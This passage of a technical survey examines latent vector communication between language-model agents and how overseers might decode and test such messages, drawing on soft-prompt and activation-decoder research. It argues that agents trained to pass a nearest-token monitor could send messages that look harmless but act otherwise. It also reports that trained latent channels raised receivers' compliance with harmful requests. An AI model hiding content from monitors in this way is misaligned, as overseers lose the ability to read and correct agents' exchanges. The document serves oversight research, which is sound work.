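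The CIPHER experiments did not test replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens during a debate. Their comparison with ordinary text debates gives a rough idea of how much words can convey. On arithmetic problems, LLaMA2-70B scored 79.5% alone, 81.1% after a text debate and 85.0% with CIPHER, so the text debate achieved 29% of CIPHER's gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 60.0%, 64.8% and 66.0%, so the text debate achieved 80% of the gain. These shares are imprecise because the gains are small and the text scores varied between runs.

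A mixture can equal the embedding of a token to which the sender gave a very low probability. In the four-token vocabulary from earlier, the embedding of "leaf" is a mixture of the other three, so a sender could send that vector while giving "leaf" almost no probability. The receiver could not distinguish the vector from the token "leaf", so reading it as "leaf" would correctly describe what the receiver got but not what the sender predicted. Such exact matches are probably rare in large models, since Grivas and colleagues seldom found tokens inside the hull of the others.

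### Hidden states that pass through an adapter

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a method in which the sender writes a plan for a task. The message consists of the sender's last-layer hidden states, one from just before each token of the plan. This case is unusually favourable for an output-side reading because the sender used these states to choose the tokens, so multiplying them by the sender's output matrix should recover much of the plan.

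Before reaching the receiver, though, those hidden states pass through an adapter, a small trained network with a self-attention layer and a projection. Self-attention lets each output vector draw on several positions of the message, so the third output vector need not correspond to the third word of the plan. A reading taken before the adapter describes the sender's plan, so a reader who wants to describe the receiver's input would have to compare the adapter's output with the receiver's input embeddings.

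Nothing in the training keeps that output near any token. The loss has three terms:

1. A task term rewards correct responses.
2. A separation term rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message and to a message from another task.
3. An alignment term keeps the receiver's predictions close to those based on the written plan.

All three depend on the receiver's predictions, not on the distance between a vector and a word. Another part of the training does tie the adapter weakly to words. The researchers replaced a random share of each message, starting from its first position, with the token embeddings of the plan, so the adapter had to handle both kinds of input.

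Du and colleagues also gave the receiver the written plan instead of the vectors, which amounts to a substitution test with a perfect transcript of the sender's words. The table shows success rates on household tasks in a simulated home that the receiver had not seen in training. The last column shows the share of the vectors' benefit that remained when the receiver got the text instead.

| Receiver | No message (%) | Written plan (%) | Vectors (%) | Share kept (%) |
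|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2 | 62.4 | 65.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.0 | 47.3 | 57.5 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4 | 60.8 | 70.9 | 19 |

The low shares do not prove that the vectors carry something words cannot express, because Interlat trains the receiver to use vectors. Models that Du and colleagues trained on complete written plans scored 64.9%, 50.8% and 70.8% on the same tasks, and two of these scores are within a percentage point of the vector results. For those two models, the text may have failed mainly because the receiver had learned a different format.

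The researchers then trained a sender to write shorter messages of as few as eight vectors. They froze the receiver and the adapter and sent the gradient back through both to the sender. In these messages, individual vectors no longer correspond to words of a plan, so the output-side reading loses its main justification. Of all these methods, this one is closest to soft-prompt training, because the loss shapes the vectors through a frozen model. One term of the loss keeps the average direction of the short message close to that of the full one, but again no term involves tokens.

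### Hidden states mapped back to the input

LatentMAS, by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, needs no training. Every agent except the last reasons in vectors for a set number of steps. At each step, it turns the hidden state h after its last layer into the next input vector e:

e = hWₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

W_in and W_out contain the tokens' input and output vectors, one row per token, and W_out⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_out. Wₐ is the least-squares best fit for mapping each token's output vector to its input vector. After the last step, the agent passes its KV cache to the next agent, and only the final agent writes text.

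This gives a reader two vectors to choose from at each step, h and e. Comparing h with the output matrix gives the token that the agent would probably have written next. Comparing e with the input matrix gives the token most similar to what the model took in. We can expect the two readings to agree only if the mapping works.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well it works in a paper called *LatentLens*, which is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Krojer and colleagues. They defined the error as

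error = ‖W_out Wₐ − W_in‖ / ‖W_in‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect mapping has an error of 0. Mapping every token to a vector of zeros would give an error of 1.

| Model | Type | Average cosine of a token's two vectors | Mapping error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Tied | 1.000 | 0.00000014 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Tied | 1.000 | 0.00000032 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untied | 0.004 | 0.919 |
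| Qwen3-14B | Untied | 0.002 | 0.919 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Untied | 0.006 | 0.938 |

In the untied models, the mapping is only slightly better than using all zeros. It reproduces about 12–16% of the input matrix's sum of squares (1 − 0.938² ≈ 0.12 and 1 − 0.919² ≈ 0.16).

In a tied model, Wₐ is almost the identity matrix, so a reader can use the same matrix for h and e. In an untied model, the choice of vector and matrix matters. Suppose h is exactly the output vector of "river". Comparing h with the output matrix will probably return "river", but the model computes its next state from the mapped vector e, which is mostly something other than the input embedding of "river". A reading of what the model took in should therefore compare e with the input matrix and report how close the match is. Comparing h directly with the input matrix would be even worse, because a token's input and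 output vectors are almost perpendicular. Yang and colleagues did not count how often the mapping changes the nearest token, and even a poor mapping could leave the right token nearest if all the others were further away.

### The same agents without the vectors

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the vectors in LatentMAS help. Earlier tests compared a team of agents with a single agent, so any gain could have come from the team's extra prompts. Their key control kept the other agents' prompts in the final agent's context but left out the vectors. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and coding, with 20 vector steps per agent.

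| Model | One agent | Team without vectors | Team with vectors | Team with text messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 81.6 | 64.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 84.4 | 56.9 | 85.7 |

Adding the vectors lowered accuracy by about 6, 17 and 27 percentage points. The damage was greatest in coding. On one set of 378 problems, the number of Qwen3-8B answers that were not valid code rose from 35 to 207.

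The causes of the accuracy loss differed between models. When the researchers removed Wₐ and fed the rescaled hidden states straight back, Qwen3-8B's accuracy recovered to 81.5%, so the poor mapping probably caused most of its loss. Qwen3-4B, whose mapping was nearly perfect, reached only 73.7%. Its accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps grew, from 79.5% with one step to 64.3% with 80. Vectors of zeros in the same positions did little harm to either model, so the extra positions did not cause the loss.

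These results conflict with those of Zou and colleagues, who reported accuracy gains of up to 14.6% over single agents and text-based teams. Yang and colleagues used one random seed and fixed the number of steps at 20 for their main comparison, whereas Zou and colleagues used between 0 and 80. But the losses are large and appear on all three models. In these runs, a sensible-looking transcript of the vectors could have made a reader think one agent was helping another, even though the final agent would have done better without the vectors.

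Other measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that even an accurate reading of the vectors may return, at most, a word for the question's general topic. They trained simple classifiers to identify the subfield of a science question from the vectors, and scored them from 0 to 100. For the first agent on Qwen3-8B, the score was 47 using the first hidden state and fell to 23 using all 20. With an agent that wrote text, it rose from 44 to 62. A classifier given only zeros scored 6. Liu estimates that a hidden state can hold more than 40,000 bits, compared with 15–17 for a token, but the LatentMAS vectors seem to use little of that capacity for details of the question.

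### Why a KV cache has no nearest token

In LatentMAS, the next agent receives the KV cache, not the vectors e. Nearest-token projection does not apply directly to a cache because each token in the vocabulary has an input vector and an output vector, but no standard key or value. Each layer has its own keys and values, and after the first layer, the ones a model stores for "river" depend on the text before it.

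A reader can instead examine the inputs that produced the cache. Zou and colleagues proved that passing on the cache has the same effect as giving the next agent those inputs, so a reading of the inputs is relevant to what the receiver does. Some inputs are ordinary text, such as the question and the sender's instructions, and the rest are the vectors e. An overseer who stored only the caches would have none of these vectors to look up.

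### Token names as coordinates

*J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts token names into the messages themselves. One of the method's two channels, J, describes a hidden state from the sender's middle layers with 32 tokens and a number for each.

To calculate the numbers, the researchers first assigned every token v a direction b_v of length 1 at that layer. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state would, on average, affect the model's later tendency to produce each token. For a hidden state r, the number for token v is the cosine

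c(v) = (b_v · r) / ‖r‖

The sender transmits the 32 tokens with the highest values. The receiver looks up its own directions for those tokens and finds a vector whose dot products with them nearly match the values. It then rescales that vector and adds it to its own hidden state.

The token names therefore only locate the vector, much as someone can give a house's position by its distances from a church and a mill, even if the house has nothing to do with either. A list containing "apoptosis" (a form of cell death) and "inhibition" does not mean that anything inhibits apoptosis, because the list has no grammar and no way to mark a negation.

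The numbers can mislead too, because the directions overlap. Suppose "apoptosis" has the direction (1, 0) in the sender and "inhibition" has (0.8, 0.6). A hidden state that points exactly along "apoptosis" gives the numbers 1.0 and 0.8, and the value for "inhibition" is high only because of the overlap. The same list can also stand for different vectors in different receivers. A receiver with the same two directions recovers (1, 0), but one whose direction for "inhibition" is (0, 1) instead recovers (1, 0.8), which points about 39 degrees away.

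The names can still indicate a topic. Wang and colleagues examined the message for a medical question whose answer involves apoptosis, although neither the question nor the answer choices used the word. "Apoptosis" appeared at 68 of the message's 400 positions, but at only two in a message for a different question. Tokens containing "apopt" made up 1.04% of the sum of all the numbers, ignoring signs, compared with 0.0145% in the other message.

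That is a clear difference, but a reader who did not know the answer would have to pick out the relevant 1% of the message's 12,800 entries. The receiver also gave the right answer and the same explanation without the J channel, so in this case it did not need the message, even though the token names matched the message's topic.

### From soft prompts to agent messages

None of these studies shows a message whose nearest tokens spell out a false instruction. The case for expecting one comes from soft prompts:

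1. Some soft prompts make a model do one task while their nearest tokens describe another.
2. This is possible because a model can respond differently to vectors in the same Voronoi cell, and training can find vectors that use this freedom.
3. A vector message reaches the receiver in the same form as a soft prompt, as freely chosen vectors in its input.
4. Therefore, a vector message can make the receiver do one thing while its nearest tokens describe another.

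Khashabi and colleagues' experiments support the first two premises, at least for GPT-2 and simple classification tasks. The third is only partly true of the methods above.

| Method | What the receiver acts on | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Input vectors | Weighted averages of token embeddings |
| Interlat | Input vectors | Only what the adapter can produce |
| LatentMAS | KV cache | Only what the sender's inputs can produce |
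| J-Comm, J channel | A change to a middle layer | Combinations of 32 token directions |

If a receiver accepts any input vectors, someone could send it a wayward prompt as a message, so the conclusion adds little to the first premise. This shows that misleading messages are possible, but an overseer also needs to know whether a particular sender is likely to produce them, which depends on how its developers trained it.

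Some senders, such as those in CIPHER and LatentMAS, have no trained channel, so no training has pushed their messages toward vectors whose effects differ from those of their nearest tokens. A misleading vector is also unlikely to arise by chance, given Trabucco and colleagues' results with random noise. The more likely problems are missing information and side effects that no token describes. The side effects can be serious, as the invalid code in Yang and colleagues' tests shows. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that two Qwen3-4B agents using LatentMAS scored 83.2% on a set of mathematics problems, while a Qwen3-4B receiver with no message scored 88.2%.

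A channel trained only for task success is closer to an ordinary soft prompt. Its nearest tokens should usually be gibberish, with an occasional plausible but wrong word. The training can also have unintended effects. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that unchanged receivers were more likely to comply with harmful requests when messages came through channels trained only on harmless tasks than when they came as text.

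In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each message combines six vectors with a short text that states the agent's answer. The training ties the vectors to written reasoning, as CODI's does, so they might be readable too. But Mou and colleagues describe decoding the vectors as an open problem, and people following the exchange can read only the text.

The soft-prompt evidence applies best to a sender trained to look harmless. Suppose a company monitors its agents' messages by their nearest tokens and trains the agents to pass the monitor. The reward for passing would act much like the penalty that Khashabi and colleagues used to keep prompts near a chosen text. The training would favour any vectors that did the task and had acceptable nearest tokens, even if nobody at the company intended deception.

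Disguising messages could be harder than disguising a soft prompt, because the sender has to compute new vectors for every question. But each message has to work for only one question, like the shifts that Saglam and Kalogerias fitted to single prompts.

Khashabi and colleagues' four-vector prompts ended up far from their target text, so short messages may also be harder to disguise, if the result holds for larger models and other tasks. HyLaT's six-vector messages and Interlat's shortest messages are not much longer than those prompts, while J-Comm's messages have 400 positions.

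### Messages made of a few likely tokens

The best reply to this argument is that designers can restrict the messages. J-Comm's other channel, H, sends mixtures like CIPHER's, but each mixture contains at most ten tokens, chosen from those to which the sender assigns the highest probabilities. Ten weights must add up to 1, so only nine can vary freely. Once the tokens are fixed, a message of 14 such vectors has 126 adjustable numbers, compared with the 17,920 in Khashabi and colleagues' prompts, so there is much less room to hide an unrelated task.

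The restriction also makes nearest-token lookup unnecessary, because the system can log the tokens and their weights, and anyone with the receiver's embeddings can rebuild each vector exactly. For the uncertain digit in the earlier example, the log would contain "9" at 0.40, "6" at 0.35 and "7" at 0.25, while a nearest-token transcript would contain only "9".

Omitting the J channel, which is harder to read, seems to lower performance only modestly. On four of seven benchmarks, a Qwen3-8B sender and a Qwen3-4B receiver scored higher with the H channel alone than with text. Adding the J channel improved the results on all seven, by 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Developers who want the best scores would therefore have a reason to add it.

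A complete log does not guarantee a faithful reading. In Marro and colleagues' experiment, even a mixture of "apples" and "bananas" could produce the answer "green". If developers train a sender and receiver together, the two could also develop a code in the mixture's exact weights. A sender trained to look harmless might change which tokens it rates as likely. The restriction reduces the room for a false reading, but someone still has to test what the mixtures do.

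No one appears to have published a waywardness experiment on an actual agent channel, so applying the soft-prompt results to agent messages is an argument by analogy. In the closest work, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a channel between diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Each message consisted of four vectors. They tested whether a message's content mattered by swapping messages between questions, and argued that this test made it unnecessary to translate the vectors into sentences. They did not train the messages to resemble a chosen text.

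Interlat's method for short messages would suit such an experiment because it already freezes the receiver and passes the loss back to the sender. Researchers could add Khashabi and colleagues' penalty to the adapter's output, with a harmless text as the target. They could then measure how often the nearest tokens match that text on new questions and how well the receiver still does its task.

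## How a reading of a vector can be tested

Nearest-token lookup ignores what the model does with a vector. Other decoders feed the vector to a language model, which writes a description of it. The description can be longer than the prompt and can cover what several vectors do together. It is usually fluent, which makes it easy to read but can also make a wrong description convincing. These decoders are therefore useful only with a test that does not depend on how plausible the description sounds.

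### Having the model describe its own prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT, which has a frozen model describe a soft prompt trained for that same model:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the hidden states at some layer ℓ.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks with their labels, such as sorting emails into "spam or not spam", followed by one placeholder "x" for each vector in the soft prompt.
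3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a layer ℓ*, replace the hidden states of the placeholders with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it processes the inserted states as a task description, it should write out the soft prompt's task in the same format.

The researchers tried this on three Llama models with four of the five datasets that Khashabi and colleagues had used. They left out TREC because its soft prompts performed poorly and were hard to interpret. The best descriptions named every label, such as "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world" for a soft prompt that sorted news stories. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompts became longer and more accurate. Some relevant labels still appeared when the researchers removed the example tasks from the second prompt, so those examples were not the source of the labels.

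Even an incomplete description could show where a soft prompt worked poorly. SST-5 sorts film reviews into five grades, but the descriptions often named only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With the soft prompts described this way, the model also did poorly on the missing grades, labelling about half of the "terrible" reviews as "bad".

Ramati and colleagues also looked for hidden biases. They trained prompts on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which some words are correlated with certain labels, and asked the model which features it used for each label. The model's predictions tended to lean towards the matching label when its answer contained one of those words, but on average showed no such lean when it did not. This is encouraging for cases like the biased hiring prompt, but the researchers already had a list of suspicious words to look for.

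### The choice of layers

InSPEcT's output depends heavily on which layer the hidden states are taken from and which layer they are moved to. In one test on film reviews with no example tasks, moving them from layer 22 to layer 8 produced a passage about a very positive film review, while moving them from layer 9 to layer 12 produced a remark about the positive impact of social media on society.

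Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most pairs of layers gave nonsense. Trying all 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B took them about 25 minutes per dataset. They chose the best pair by comparing each pair's output with the correct labels or task description. Someone inspecting an unknown prompt has no correct description, and if they chose the most sensible output instead, they could get a reading that is plausible but wrong.

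A pair of layers that works on known prompts may not work on unknown ones. For a large set of synthetic classification tasks, Kongsomjit and colleagues chose a pair using 50 training tasks, but it recovered none of the labels of new tasks.

### A translator trained on known pairs

Their own method trains a translator instead of searching. The translator starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the soft prompts were made for, and is trained on pairs of a 20-vector soft prompt and a text. They trained one version on most of a set of 5,500 synthetic classification tasks, with each task's five labels as the text, and another on 539 varied language tasks, with the written instructions and ten paraphrases of each as the text.

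| Test | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic classification tasks | Share of labels named | 0.80 | 0 |
| SST-5 | Share of labels named | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| TREC | Share of labels named | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 96 new varied tasks | Word overlap with the true instruction | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Both methods named all the labels for the other three datasets. The overlap of 0.24 on varied tasks is low. The researchers also read the translations themselves and judged most to be only partly related to the task.

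The translator for varied tasks also added details. Its description of the news task listed "entertainment" and "health" alongside the four real topics. It described the task of telling subjective from objective sentences as being about Amazon food reviews. For SST-5, it produced a fluent but entirely wrong instruction to sort sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO".

The training texts may also cause a problem, because they describe the task a soft prompt was meant to learn, which can differ from what it does. One prompt for telling apart sentences about pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was right only 41% of the time, yet the translator named all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns what a task is but not how the prompt solves it. If a hiring prompt were trained on biased decisions and paired with an instruction that never mentioned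 the bias, that pair would not teach the translator to mention it. The training pairs also contained no prompts built to mislead, so the translator's accuracy on such prompts is unknown.

In the substitution test, the translations reached 32% of the soft prompts' score, partly because of how they were selected. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten translations and kept the one that did best on the task's training examples. Without this selection, the translations reached about 26% of the soft prompts' score (0.18 out of 0.7). An overseer without labelled examples of the task could instead choose the translation that makes the model's outputs most similar to those it gives with the soft prompt.

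Most translations contained some useful information. About 84% did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47% for InSPEcT. The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a model from another family, so they did not depend on quirks of the original model.

### Training a prompt inside a phrase

A soft prompt can also be trained to be easier to describe. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, Maher did this with a soft prompt for "Be concise.", whose nearest tokens were gibberish. When Maher asked the model what the original prompt meant, one answer mentioned summarising "in a concise way", but others were unrelated, such as "Rewrite."

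Maher then trained the four vectors inside phrases such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___.", choosing among the phrases at each training step. Because the phrase is already a command, the vectors only have to supply its content. The new prompt closed 99% of the gap to the written instruction, up from 97%, and the model now described it as "Be concise."

The model's descriptions of a prompt for answering in Spanish improved in a similar way. With ordinary training, the descriptions were in Spanish, because the prompt affected them as well as the answers. After training inside phrases, the model described the prompt in English as "Please respond in Spanish."

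Only whoever trains the prompt can use this method, so it does not help someone who receives a finished one. Maher tested three behaviours on one small model. The third was a dramatic literary style that Maher had produced by changing the model's hidden states, so there was no written instruction to compare with. For this prompt, the model generated the description "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fits the style, but also "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", which contains an apparently invented name.

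### Fluent decoders that invent details

Such inventions are common in decoders that describe hidden states. Researchers at Anthropic introduced one type, the natural language autoencoder, in 2026. One model writes a short description of a hidden state, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

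Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four of these decoders that Anthropic had released. The descriptions were informative enough that a separate model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the original text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions. For example, one text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a decoder's description gave three other names.

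When Lek and colleagues trained their own decoders of this type, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A possible explanation, from Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a description can identify a hidden state without being true of it. For example, if the decoder wrote "Kristopher Ellis" whenever a text revealed the real name behind a stage name, the reconstructing model could learn what "Kristopher Ellis" stood for and recover the hidden state well, but a human reader would believe something false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately.

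The 76–93% figure may overstate how often the decoders were wrong about the hidden states. Lek and colleagues compared the decoders' claims with the text the model had read, but a hidden state may also include guesses that go beyond that text.

A decoder can also be right for the wrong reason. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect the decoder's own knowledge. If a hidden state shows that the text asked for the capital of France, the decoder can add "Paris" whether or not the model under study had worked that out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invention, vagueness and this kind of confusion as current problems with decoders that answer questions about hidden states.

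One way to test a decoder's reading is to sample several answers and check how often they agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested decoders on finding a secret word that a model had learned but did not reveal in its outputs. The decoders' stated confidence did not usefully predict whether their answers were correct. For free-text answers, the best predictor was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Comparing samples can expose details that a decoder makes up at random, but not a mistake that it makes every time.

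### What the substitution test can catch

The substitution test detects an invented detail if that detail changes what the model does when given the text. The description with "RETWEET" would fail on film reviews because it tells the model to output the wrong labels. But the test could miss the mention of Amazon food reviews, because a model given that text might still sort the sentences correctly.

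InSPEcT supplies more cases of accurate descriptions that fail the test. Ramati and colleagues used three of its descriptions as prompts:

| Task | Description used as a prompt | Accuracy with soft prompt (%) | Accuracy with description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | A list of the four topics plus "Entertainment" | 95 | 8.4 |
| SST-2 | Identify the sentiment as positive, negative or neutral | 90 | 75 |
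| Subj | A definition of "subjective" | 96 | 62 |

Guessing among the four AGNews topics would give about 25% accuracy, so the 8.4% result probably means the model often did not answer with a topic. The description named the topics but did not instruct the model to choose one. A fairer test would include the same instruction about the answer format in every condition, including the one with no description.

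A text can also pass the test and still mislead people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained embeddings for new words that changed how Gemma-3-4B answered, then had the model explain the words. Their plug-in evaluation is a form of the substitution test. Across seven behaviours, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples, and long descriptions of the words closed 83%.

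Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model. A person would not guess from "lack" that the new word makes answers shorter.

A text can even score higher on this test than the vector it is supposed to describe. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, the long description closed 127% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%. A description that Hewitt and colleagues printed for this word contained instructions to reply with random words or refuse to engage fully, which is quite different from giving a wrong answer. The score measured only how wrong the answers were, so it could not distinguish these behaviours. Using several measures of behaviour would help, as would having people read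 the text and predict the model's answers before seeing them.

### Replacing a message between agents

For messages between agents, there is an earlier question to settle: does the receiver use the content of the message at all? Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied this with a message replacement test. They kept the receiver's prompt and settings the same and compared four conditions:

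- **No message.**
- **Another example's message**, which the sender produced for a different question and which has about the same length.
- **A self-generated message**, which the receiver produces by the same method and with the same amount of computation.
- **The true message**, which the sender produced for the current question.

The total effect of a message on accuracy is then the sum of two parts:

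true − none = (other − none) + (true − other)

Giving the receiving agent another example's message instead of no message shows the effect of receiving any message of this kind. Giving it the true message instead of another example's shows the effect of having content about the right question. Zhang and Emu applied the test to LatentMAS, in which agents pass on their KV caches. The table gives the effects on accuracy in percentage points.

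| Model and benchmark | True − none | Other − none | True − other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, receiving any such message lowered the score by 6.17 points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. The total change of −1.00 is small only because these two effects nearly cancel. A total can also overstate the effect of content. Qwen3-8B gained 10 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but a message about a different problem produced most of that gain.

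Giving the receiver a message it generated itself tests whether it needed another agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2 points better with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be chance. Content about the right question can therefore help even when the receiver could have produced it alone. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own, but this comparison used only 40 problems and one run, so the estimates are imprecise.

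Zhang and Emu also distinguish the information in a message from the information that the receiver uses. A decoder might correctly read the sender's uncertainty about its answer from a message, even though that uncertainty has no effect on the receiver. The reading would then be accurate about the message but would not explain the receiver's behaviour.

### A fact that only the sender has

If swapping messages makes no difference, the channel may carry nothing, or the receiver may not need what it carries. To separate these explanations, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) used questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender saw a list of four made-up names, each with a random code word. The receiver saw one code word and had to choose the name that went with it.

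Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly when given the true KV cache from LatentMAS. With a cache from a sender that had seen an irrelevant list, it got 23–25% right, which is about chance. With another example's cache, about 64% of its answers matched the correct option for that other example, so the receiver was clearly using the cache's content even when it was wrong for the question.

On ordinary benchmarks, the same test found almost no effect of content. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five runs for each comparison. In all seven comparisons with Qwen3 models, the results ruled out an effect larger than 2.8 points, a threshold based on the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues reported for LatentMAS. In a test on medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered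 the score by only 0.4. A researcher who tested only zeros might have concluded that the receiver relied on the sender's thoughts about the question.

On GSM8K, Zhang and Emu found content effects of +5.17 points for Qwen3-4B and −2.29 for Qwen3-8B. Cheng and colleagues collected many more answers and found effects of +1.52 and 0.00. The two studies used different questions, but the apparent reversal between model sizes in Zhang and Emu's results was probably mostly noise.

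Cheng and colleagues also ran their private-fact test on two other systems. They detected no transfer of the private facts through C2C, which uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for use by another. KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, did about 9 points better with the true cache than with another example's. A good result for one channel is therefore weak evidence about another, and there would be reason to doubt a decoder that produced private facts from C2C's converted caches.

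### Changing the sender's fact

Swapping whole messages changes everything in them at once. In their October 2026 study of diffusion agents, Gazzaev and colleagues instead changed only one fact in the sender's context, let the sender produce a new message, and checked whether the receiver's answer changed to match.

On questions about chains of made-up facts, a small model called Tiny-A2D answered 8.6% correctly with no message, 72.9% with the true message and 9.3% with a message from another example. After the researchers changed a fact, it gave the new correct answer 72.9% of the time. The larger Dream-7B was tested on a task in which one agent knew which of ten codes to look up and the other had the table of codes. When the researchers changed the code in the table, the receiver gave the new code every time.

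Another test used QASC, a set of science questions that each require two facts, with one fact given to each agent. Accuracy was 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the true messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. The wrong messages lowered accuracy far below the no-message level, so the content of the messages clearly mattered.

It is less clear what that content was. The researchers trained the channel for QASC with a classifier that encouraged it to preserve the correct answer's label in each message. They also drew the replacement messages from questions with a different label where possible. A message might therefore have conveyed a scientific fact, or merely something like "choose option C". Replacing it would lower accuracy in either case, so an overseer who wants to know what the agents tell each other would still need a translation.

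### Joining the two tests

A replacement test can show that the receiver uses a message's content, but it can't identify that content. A substitution test can show that a text is enough to produce part of the message's effect, but it can't rule out that the message contained something more. Together, the two tests can check a specific claim about a message.

Suppose a sender has a stock list, and a receiver has to name the warehouse that holds a spare pump: Leeds, Hull, York or Bath. A decoder reads the sender's vector message as "The pump is in Leeds." The reading could be tested as follows:

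1. Give the receiver the vectors and record its answer.
2. Give it the reading as text in place of the vectors.
3. Change "Leeds" to "Hull" in the text and ask again.
4. Change the stock list so that the pump is in Hull, and have the sender produce a new message. Decode the new message, and also give its vectors to the receiver.

If the reading is right and the receiver uses it, the four answers should be Leeds, Leeds, Hull and Hull, and the new reading should name Hull. If the decoder had wrongly produced "York", the receiver would probably answer "Leeds" to the vectors and "York" to the text. The altered text in step 3 checks that the receiver is using the stated fact rather than, for example, naming Leeds because most parts are there. Step 4 checks that the reading changes with the vectors, because a decoder that always produced "Leeds" could otherwise pass.

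A single message could match by luck, so the test needs many questions with different answers. These made-up results show how to interpret the scores:

| What the receiver gets | Correct warehouse (%) |
|---|---|
| No message | 25 |
| Another question's vectors | 24 |
| True vectors | 95 |
| Reading of the true vectors, as text | 81 |
| Correct fact, as text | 97 |

The gap between 95% and 24% shows that the receiver uses the content. The reading keeps (81 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 80%, of the vectors' effect. The receiver scores 97% when it gets the correct fact as text, so the missing 20% must come mainly from wrong readings. At these rates, about one reading in six would be wrong. A nearest-token reading could be tested the same way, and its score would be directly comparable.

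Researchers can also edit a reading and turn it back into a vector. Ramati and colleagues suggested this for soft prompts, and the Anthropic team behind natural language autoencoders did it for hidden states. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the description of a hidden state midway through a rhyming couplet mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". The team changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version and used the difference to steer the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This test connects the words to the vectors more directly than editing a text message does. But the added vector may work like a new instruction to write "mouse", whatever the original state contained.

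None of the three replacement studies decoded its messages, so the combined test has not yet been done on a real channel. Even a perfect score would cover only the fact being tested. Huzaifa and colleagues found that some trained channels made the receiver more willing to follow harmful requests, and the pump message could do the same without changing any of the four answers about the warehouse. To look for such effects, the overseer could send the receiver various unrelated requests, once with the vectors and once with the reading as text, and compare its behaviour. A consistent difference would suggest that the reading left something out.
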